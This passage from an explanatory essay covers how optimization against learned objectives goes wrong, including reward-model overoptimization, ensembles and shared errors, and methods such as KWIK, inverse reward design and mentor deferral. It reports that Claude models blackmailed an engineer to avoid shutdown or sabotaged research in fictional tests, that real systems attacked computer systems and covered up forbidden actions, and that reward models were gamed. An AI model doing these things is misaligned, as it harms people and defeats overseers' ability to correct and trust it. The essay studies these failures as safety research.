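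The theorem explains why the gains stop but not why they reverse. An ideal proxy would rate every answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, and searching harder against it would never make results worse on average. The decline after the peak must therefore come from differences between trained networks and this ideal. The theorem also assumes that answers are independent, which is a strong assumption because a real reward model learns something about many answers from each comparison. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens if developers choose comparisons as they go. The greenhouse regression, where a few unusual seasons were more informative than many ordinary ones, suggests that this could help a good deal.

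Both studies treat the gold score as the truth, although it comes from another learned model. This is useful for the present argument because the proxy learned to reproduce the gold model's choices, so the growing gap between their scores shows that search has found answers on which the two models disagree. It is less useful for finding out what people would have thought of the answers.

### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes

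Eisenstein and colleagues tested disagreement more directly in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, and made five reward models from each, again varying the seed. All 25 reward models learned from the same comparisons and were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons held back for testing. When the researchers optimized a language model against one reward model, the others often gave the resulting answers very different scores, and a higher score from one reward model did not reliably mean a higher score from another.

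The reward models fitted the same data equally well but rated unfamiliar answers differently, and optimizing against one of them produced such answers. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in image classifiers, but without search. Of the experiments here, this one most closely matches the last two steps of the argument.

An obvious response is to optimize against several reward models together, as Coste and colleagues did in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). They used five reward models that differed in their random seeds, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human mistakes. They tested two cautious rules, one using the lowest of the five scores and the other subtracting a penalty when the scores varied. When the system chose among finished answers, these rules almost eliminated the decline in gold reward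 and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they prevented the decline when combined with a small KL penalty. Several later studies, including *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), build the reward models' uncertainty into training.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, especially when the members were trained separately from the start rather than differing only in the final stage of training. But some failures persisted with every ensemble. Language models trained to be helpful gave more and more of their answers as lists, and models trained to write faithful summaries of news articles included fewer and fewer numbers.

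The numbers missing from the summaries are the best example in these studies of optimization changing a variable that the objective left out. The objective rewarded consistency with the article but had no separate term for being specific. A summary without figures cannot get one wrong, so being vague made it easier to score well. All the reward models rated the vague summaries favourably, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the problem.

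### Errors that no disagreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why ensembles fail in this way. Suppose J judges rate a plan, and each judge's error is c + uⱼ, where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ belongs to judge j alone. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

variance of the average rating's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

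expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' ratings and their mean. The shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. With five judges, three cases look like this:

| Shared error, Var(c) | Individual error, Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
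| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The judges in the first two rows disagree equally, but their average is six times as uncertain in the second row. The judges in the third row nearly agree, but their average is still about five times as uncertain as in the first. Adding judges to the second row would never bring the variance of their average below 1.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the ratings alone can remove this blind spot, because the ratings stay the same if a plan's true value rises by some amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount. Noticing that every value hypothesis leaves out the neighbours' water, for example, takes evidence from outside the panel.

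Search then favors candidates whose average rating is too high because of the remaining error. Suppose this error has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and the judges have no fixed bias. Then the best-rated of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 32 candidates, this limit is about 1.2 in the first row and 2.9 in the second.

Afrin and Shihab's measurements on real judges suggest that shared errors are large. In one test, a panel of four provided about as much independent information as 1.5 judges. This figure could be too pessimistic, because they measured the judges' errors against the ratings of a model outside the panel, and they prove that random mistakes by that model look exactly like errors the whole panel shares.

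Their cleanest experiment used school maths problems, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible panels of one to five judges. On 120 test problems, choosing the solution with the full panel's highest average rating gave a correct one 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution available. Using the lowest rating instead of the average, or penalizing disagreement, gave 10.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Compared with single judges, the full panel clearly reduced the overstatement of the winning score but picked correct solutions only about three percentage points more often. Only 3% of the model's solutions were correct, so these results may be a poor guide to stronger systems.

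These results seem at odds with the large gains that Coste and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that their five reward models shared data and design, while the gold model differed from each of them partly by chance and partly because the researchers had reversed some labels to add noise. Ensembles are best at removing random mistakes. The reversed labels were the same for every model, but networks that start from different seeds can still fit such noise in different ways. However, an earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022), which Afrin and Shihab cite, found that the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its actual errors.

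### Language models that were asked to keep a balance

The experiments so far used an explicit search to optimize a learned score. Language models that act as agents have no such search built in, so whether they also drive variables to extreme values is an open question. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model managed simple simulations, with ten 100-step runs of each. At every step, the model received the full history and a separate reward for each goal.

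In one simulation, two models each had to keep a single bodily quantity near a target while random changes disturbed it, and both mostly succeeded. Another simulation had two such quantities, which did not affect each other. Each had a target of 100 and a penalty of 10 points for every unit of deviation once the quantity was more than 10 units away. In some runs, a model kept one quantity close to its target and pushed the other far beyond it.

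In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of the second resource until that quantity was almost 11,000 units too high, while the first was six units from its target. At step 99, the model received a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of nearly 110,000 for the excess.

In a third simulation, the model could collect a total of ten units per step, divided between two goals, and each additional unit for a goal earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a nearly equal split but drifted toward the first goal, and from step 11 it gave that goal everything. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. An equal split would have earned about a third more from collecting alone. In the last step, the penalty for imbalance was 460 points, more than the roughly 254 points earned from collecting over all 100 steps. A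 hint that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent such runs.

These outcomes look like the ones Russell describes, but the cause must be different because, unlike in the exchange argument, the rewards here included every variable and going to extremes lowered the score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. One is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions, which would mean that an agent can go to extremes without optimizing anything. Such copying would resemble the silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

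Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for patterns by hand and reported no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded from beginning to end, and models have improved a lot since 2024. The study shows that a system can describe a balanced goal correctly, pursue it for dozens of steps and then stop pursuing it, but not how often current models do this.

### How trained values carry over to unfamiliar cases

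Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on what it learns from the ones they choose. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one, a model that learned it was about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

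The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the AI behaving well. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Three million tokens (pieces of text) from a very different dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself was never in a position to blackmail anyone. The advice worked largely because each answer had been rewritten to fit Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to act. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

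The two models scored nearly the same on the original tests, but the one trained on advice did best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like examples had lowered the test score without lowering misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

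This is direct evidence for the fifth step of the argument. Agreement on familiar cases did not show how the models would act in other cases, just as twenty good seasons could not show what the grower values. The comparison is not exact, because the models learned from different data and the researchers observed the models' behaviour, not their ratings of plans.

The study also contains some of the best evidence that unfamiliar situations need not lead to disaster. Good behaviour carried over from giving advice to acting alone, which is a considerably different task. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved blackmail. Ordinary safety training also carried over better when it included descriptions of tools the model never needed. Variety and explanation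 seem to help a model find the intended interpretation among the many that fit its training data, which supports Grace's view that richer data leaves smaller errors.

How far this goes is less clear. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods carry over much better than others, and they warn that a rate of zero on their tests does not rule out harmful behaviour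 that the tests miss.

Behaviour may also become a poorer guide to what a model has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two models with different aims could then produce similar answers and explanations, and an observer would have to look at their internal activity to tell them apart.

### Which steps the experiments reach

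The experiments bear on the six steps very unevenly.

| Step | Evidence from learned objectives |
|---|---|
| 1. The objective omits things people care about | Direct, though often by the researchers' design |
| 2. The omitted variables share limits with the objective | None that varies the shared limit; the support is mathematical and economic |
| 3. Strong search pushes them to extremes | Analogous: summaries without numbers, the silent teacher |
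| 4. The resulting plans are unlike past cases | Direct for images and designs, but without a count of variables at their limits |
| 5. Hypotheses that fit past cases have had no test there | Direct: reward models with different seeds, and the comparison by Kutasov and colleagues |
| 6. Search lands where they disagree | Direct for reward models, on short pieces of text |

The experiments leave the largest gap at the second and third steps, which are the ones Russell's original sentence describes. Pihlakas and Kuriakose observed extreme values, but in variables that were part of the reward. The reward-model studies found disagreement but mostly reported scores. The features they did track, such as length and lists, were ones that the reward models scored highly.

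None of these studies measured both how far ignored variables moved towards their limits and how much several value models disagreed about the result. *Helping or Herding?* comes closest because it tracked both certain text features and the disagreement between reward models. It did not test whether the reward models disagreed about the answers with the most extreme features, and in its clearest examples they agreed.

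## What an agent can do when its value hypotheses disagree

An agent that keeps several value hypotheses can compare a plan's scores under each of them before acting. If the scores differ, the agent can ask somebody, or choose a plan that doesn't score badly under any hypothesis. It can also look for disagreements before it has to act, or let people change its objective as the work goes on. All of these can work in small problems, but they are harder to use with many variables, because a plan may be strange in hundreds of ways and people won't have time to settle all the doubts this raises.

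### Asking, with a limit on the number of questions

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learning framework called KWIK. An opponent picks the true hypothesis from a known set and then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or asks for it. The run fails if any prediction is wrong by more than a tolerance ε. The learner must keep the probability of failure below some small δ and the total number of questions below a fixed bound.

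When the set of hypotheses is finite and the answers are exact, the procedure is short:

1. Work out what each surviving hypothesis predicts for the new case.
2. If the predictions agree within the tolerance, output one of them.
3. If they don't, ask, and discard every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

Two predictions that differ can't both be right, so each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. A learner with N hypotheses therefore asks at most N − 1 questions. A greenhouse agent with only the yield and leisure hypotheses would ask once, the first time it considered a season on which the two disagree.

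There are infinitely many linear hypotheses, but d questions are enough for d variables if the answers are exact. The learner predicts a rating only when the new case is a weighted sum of cases whose ratings it has, because the new rating is then the same weighted sum of those ratings. In the earlier example with crates picked, days off and crates eaten, people ate the whole crop in every recorded season. They also eat everything in the season (10, 1, 10), so the learner can calculate its rating. It can't calculate the rating of (10, 1, 0), the season with the inedible crop, so it asks the grower. If the grower rates that season at 1, the unknown number t must be −1, and the learner never has to ask about these three variables again.

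Li and colleagues contrast this with a learner that guesses. In their example, an agent chooses among three routes and learns the cost of a stretch of road only by using it. After one trip, ordinary regression could estimate a cost of 13 for the route the agent took and 14 for each of the others. The agent would then take the same route forever, although one of the others costs 12.

The guarantee suits planning agents unusually well because it holds even when an opponent chooses the cases, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones. It therefore still applies when the agent itself invents a bizarre season. Results based on the disagreement coefficient do require that resemblance, because they measure disagreement by how often it comes up in ordinary cases.

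The number of questions an agent may need to ask depends heavily on its hypotheses. When the answers contain random errors, the best bound that Li and colleagues give for linear hypotheses grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of variables and ε is the error tolerance. For 1,000 variables, d³ is a billion, and halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 16. Some simple rules can take even more questions to learn. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from n possible conditions. Human values may well be like this, since plenty of free time doesn't make up for poisoned fruit. A KWIK learner may need about 2^(n/2) questions to learn such a rule, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 conditions.

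A learner that is allowed to make mistakes makes at most n + 1 of them while learning the same rule, provided someone corrects it each time. It rejects any plan it is unsure about, so its only mistakes are refusals of good plans. When such refusals do little harm, requiring a learner never to accept a bad plan or refuse a good one is therefore a very inefficient form of caution.

All these guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. If it isn't, the limit on the number of questions can still hold, but the predictions may be wrong. Taylor and colleagues discuss a version of KWIK that relaxes this assumption, but even with linear hypotheses, the number of answers it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables. Taylor was also studying a weaker requirement, which MIRI describes as a grain of truth. It requires the agent's initial beliefs to give every possibility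 at least 1/k of the probability that correct beliefs would give it. Early results suggested that this could prevent catastrophic mistakes in some simple settings.

People also give wrong answers, and in the simple procedure one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) groups questions about disagreements into batches and uses a vote within each batch to decide which hypotheses to discard, so a few wrong answers do less damage.

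Developers of language models pursue a looser version of the same aim when they train a model to recognize the limits of its competence. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five, and proposes reinforcement learning to improve this. Such training may help a great deal in practice, but it provides no guarantee like KWIK's that the model will ask whenever its hypotheses differ.

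### Planning for the worst case

When nobody is available to answer its questions, the agent can choose the plan whose lowest rating under any plausible hypothesis is highest. This helps only if the plausible hypotheses include ones that rate a strange plan poorly. An agent that takes its instructions literally has only one hypothesis, so this rule doesn't change which plan it chooses.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to recover the others. They treat the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. Let φ be a list of a route's features, such as the distance it covers on grass, and let w be a list of weights, so that the route's true reward is w · φ. A robot that follows the designer's written reward w̃ on the training map collects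 features φ̃ on average. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write w̃ if the resulting behaviour is good by the true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) e^(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map contains no lava. No reward the designer could have written would have sent the robot over lava there, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, even if it appears to give lava a weight of zero. Weights that make lava disastrous remain as likely as they were before, and a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it. A greenhouse agent could interpret "maximize the yield" similarly, as evidence about what the grower wants in ordinary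 seasons but not in seasons without sleep.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had the same ratio of dirt to grass, but 5% of their area was lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no label for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of those three terrains estimated the reward from the 50 numbers. A robot that optimized this formula literally could drive straight through lava, because the formula gave lava an arbitrary value. The robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and planned for the worst case, avoided the lava.

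Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. In another test, lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on the other. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target. The two sensors' readings are like the counts of crates picked and crates eaten, which always matched in the records but later differed.

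Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for scores under different hypotheses. In the earlier example, the present schedule scored 10 under both the yield and leisure hypotheses, while constant pruning scored 60 under yield and −20 under leisure. The agent chooses the present schedule because its worst score is 10, compared with −20 for constant pruning. If we add 100 to both leisure scores, the present schedule still leads by 30 under that hypothesis, but its worst score is now 10 against 60 for constant pruning, so the agent chooses constant pruning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this problem and compared several reference points. One of them sets the robot's starting state to zero under every hypothesis, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. On their maps, a reference point based on average behaviour in training worked best.

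If staying put is worth zero under every hypothesis, the agent changes something only when the change would be an improvement under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues this line of work and combines worst-case planning with such questions.

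### Deferring to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) add a person who can act in the agent's place. Their idealized agent has many models of the world, each predicting what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. The agent keeps a set of these models, taking the most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then scores each behaviour by its lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and looks for the behaviour with the highest score.

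Before acting, the agent decides whether to hand the choice to its mentor. It draws a world model and a mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over the choice falls to zero.

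The main safety result is that, for any given event E that has never happened, the agent will with high probability never be the first to cause it, as long as E is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The proof uses a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can be evidence against this model, so the agent keeps it in its set if β is close enough to 1. The worst-case reward for causing E is then zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or hands over to the mentor.

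The KL penalties described earlier failed because a reward-seeking agent exploited similar hypotheses. Here, the agent assumes the worst about anything it can't rule out, so an equally odd hypothesis makes it more cautious. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues applied the same principle to imitation by proposing a cautious base distribution.

The necessary pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

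(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the probability of the model with the disaster clause divided by w. Suppose w is one half, and the clause takes 20 bits to describe, which makes c about one millionth. To bring the bound down to 1%, the agent must set 1 − β to about five billionths. An agent that is merely 95% pessimistic gets no guarantee at all for this event.

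The theorem applies to both good and bad events, so the agent also avoids causing harmless events that have never happened before. The mentor can end this avoidance by causing the event first, which shows that the model that predicted disaster was wrong. The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

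Nobody could run this agent on a rich set of models, because the calculations would take far too long. The results about performance and handing over hold only in the limit, so they don't give a figure for how many times the mentor must step in. As in KWIK, the true model has to be in the agent's set. The agent measures success by the observed reward, so it is protected against surprises in how the world produces reward, but not against a reward that omits the grower's free time, even in familiar seasons.

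### Looking for disagreement in advance

An agent that asks only when a doubtful plan comes up may have to wait for an answer, or may act before noticing the doubt. It can instead invent cases and ask about them beforehand. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier whose labels could depend on either the type of tank or the brightness of the picture. The system could create a picture of an American tank in sunlight and ask for a label. The answer would eliminate one of the two explanations.

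Reddy and colleagues developed a method called ReQueST that does this for sequences of actions. It learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses the model to generate imaginary sequences of events. A person rates these sequences, and several reward models learn from the ratings. The method looks for sequences on which the reward models disagree, but also for sequences they rate highest or lowest and sequences unlike any the person has already seen. Because the sequences are imaginary, the agent can learn that a state is dangerous without visiting it.

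The search for highly rated sequences is the most relevant to the argument about extremes, because it lets people see what the optimizer would have chosen. In the greenhouse, an agent with hypothesis A, which counts the crates picked, would imagine the heavily sprayed crop before the season began, and the grower could then reject it without harm to anyone.

Asking the grower in advance only works if the agent's predictions are right. An agent that has seen only light spraying may predict that heavy spraying will produce ten crates of good tomatoes. The grower would approve the plan and get ten crates of poisonous ones. Asking can settle doubts about values, but the questions depend on predictions about unfamiliar plans, and the records may support those predictions no better than they support the value hypotheses.

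People can take over part of the search. Taylor and colleagues describe work by Beygelzimer and colleagues (2016) in which a learner proposes a hypothesis and asks for a counterexample. In some cases, this exponentially reduces the number of labels it needs. A counterexample could also expose something that all the agent's hypotheses leave out, such as the neighbours' water.

### Changing the objective along the way

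Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who keeps correcting the robot instead of settling their doubts in advance. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the best worst-case policy is to switch the robot off immediately, because a hostile enough robot could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out in exchange for a tiny gain in something it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an ignored attribute only when this frees resources that increase the proxy.

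They show that the person should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most true utility per unit of resource. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility. If the robot moves slowly enough relative to the time between corrections, the person can make a series of such improvements.

For example, the recommender's limit is on the sum of squares, so an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the starting state of (3, 3, 6, 6), the sensitivities are 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy of revenue and engagement is right at first. On the route in the earlier table, all four sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the designers should intervene there. If they had, users would have kept the total of 20 instead of ending at 14.1.

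A stronger result applies if the robot can hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out. The person then repeatedly chooses a proxy made of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the process converges to the best feasible state. This result also needs the compactness condition and some smoothness in the utility and the limits.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements the method needs. Suppose the recommender starts at (6, 6, 3, 3) instead. The most sensitive attributes are now diversity and well-being, so the designers should put those into the proxy, but they left them out because they were hard to measure. To identify the most sensitive attributes, the designers would also need to know how much each attribute contributes to true utility. Holding the other attributes constant is just as difficult if nobody can measure them.

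This objection is convincing against the full method. Neth also offers a more modest method, "chill optimization", which only requires people to know whether things are getting better or worse. They start with the best proxy they can find, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since things may get worse immediately. But it would have stopped the recommender near its peak, and many people who can't measure well-being can still tell when it is falling.

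Stopping in time is possible only if the harm is noticeable early. If the greenhouse is depleting an aquifer that can still supply the neighbours for another three years, the grower may see only improvement until the damage is done. Both methods also assume that the robot lets people correct it or switch it off.

### When every plan raises a question

If a plan puts 990 variables at their limits, and two hypotheses have a 2% chance of disagreeing about each direction, as assumed earlier, the chance that they agree on all 990 is about two in a billion. An agent that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree about any part of a plan will therefore ask about practically everything it wants to do, and one that gives each hypothesis a veto will do almost nothing new.

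The order of the questions makes this worse. In Soares's example, the system asks about brains only after its questions about wind and elevation have made the programmers lose interest. A fixed bound on the number of questions helps little if the crucial one comes near the end.

Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the information to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty would be getting the system to use that information in the right way. This looks easier now than it did when Soares wrote in 2015, since language models can rank such questions sensibly. They could rank brains first, but only if the list includes them.

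### Asking only when the answer matters

A system can also rank its questions by their effect on its choice. Decision analysts measure this by the value of information:

value of asking = expected rating of the best plan after the answer − expected rating of the best plan now.

To decide whether to ask a question, the agent works out which plan it would choose after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting without asking outweighs the burden of asking. An answer that wouldn't change the agent's choice has no value, however much the hypotheses disagree. For example, they might differ by 100 points over the view from the greenhouse, but if every feasible plan leaves the view as it is, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

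Suppose plan A, the current schedule, is worth 10 points under every hypothesis. Plan B is worth 20 points on average, but three questions about it are unresolved. The answer to each is equally likely to raise or lower plan B's rating by the amount shown.

| Question about plan B | Effect on its rating | Plan B after a bad answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the grower mind the change in wind? | ±2 | 18 | 0 |
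| Does the grower mind the change in elevation? | ±8 | 12 | 0 |
| Does the grower mind losing all free time? | ±40 | −20 | 15 |

A bad answer about wind or elevation still leaves plan B ahead of plan A. If the answer about free time is bad, the agent switches to plan A and gets 10 instead of −20, and if it is good, the agent keeps plan B and gets 60. The average is 35, which is 15 more than the agent expects without asking. Once it knows about free time, the answers about wind and elevation can't change its choice. If each question uses up 0.1 points of the grower's patience, the agent asks only about free time.

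This filter also works for disasters the agent considers unlikely. Suppose the agent assigns a 0.1% probability to a hypothesis under which plan B is worth −100,000, and expects plan B to be worth 60 otherwise. Without an answer, it would choose plan A. Asking is worth about 50 points, because the answer will probably let it choose plan B.

The filter does badly when many small doubts add up. Suppose plan B is still worth 20 on average but raises 100 separate questions, each with an independent effect of ±8. No single answer can bring plan B below 12, which still beats plan A, so each question has a value of zero and the agent asks none of them. But the combined effects have a standard deviation of 8 × √100 = 80 points. Plan B is worse than plan A about 46% of the time, and knowing all 100 answers would be worth about 27 points, while asking all the questions would subtract only 10. Search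 tends to find plans that are extreme in a hundred respects at once, so this failure is likely to be common where the filter is most needed.

The agent could calculate the value of sets of questions instead, but 100 questions have about 10³⁰ possible subsets. A simpler solution is to ask one question about the whole plan, namely whether the grower prefers plan B to plan A. If the grower can answer correctly, this question is worth the same 27 points, minus 0.1 for asking. When the grower rejects the plan, the agent tries its next candidate. If half of such plans are acceptable, it will need about two questions on average. If only one in 1,000 is acceptable, it will need about 1,000, unless it learns from the refusals that plans of this kind are usually bad.

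The filter also relies on the agent's own probabilities. In the table, asking about free time is worth 15 points because the agent considers both answers equally likely. If it were 99.9% sure that the grower doesn't mind, the value would fall to 0.03 points, and it would go ahead without asking. If the agent were wrong, the grower would lose 30 points compared with plan A. When all the hypotheses share an error, the agent calculates that asking about it is worth zero points, however high the stakes.

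Asking the programmers about a whole plan raises this problem in another form. Nobody can read a list of 1,000 variables, so the agent has to summarize the plan, and it would naturally include whatever its hypotheses treat as important. A summary of Soares's animatronic figures might accurately report how many there are, how often they smile, how high above sea level they stand and which way the wind blows. If none of the agent's hypotheses gives weight to brains, the summary would not mention them, and the programmers might well approve the plan.
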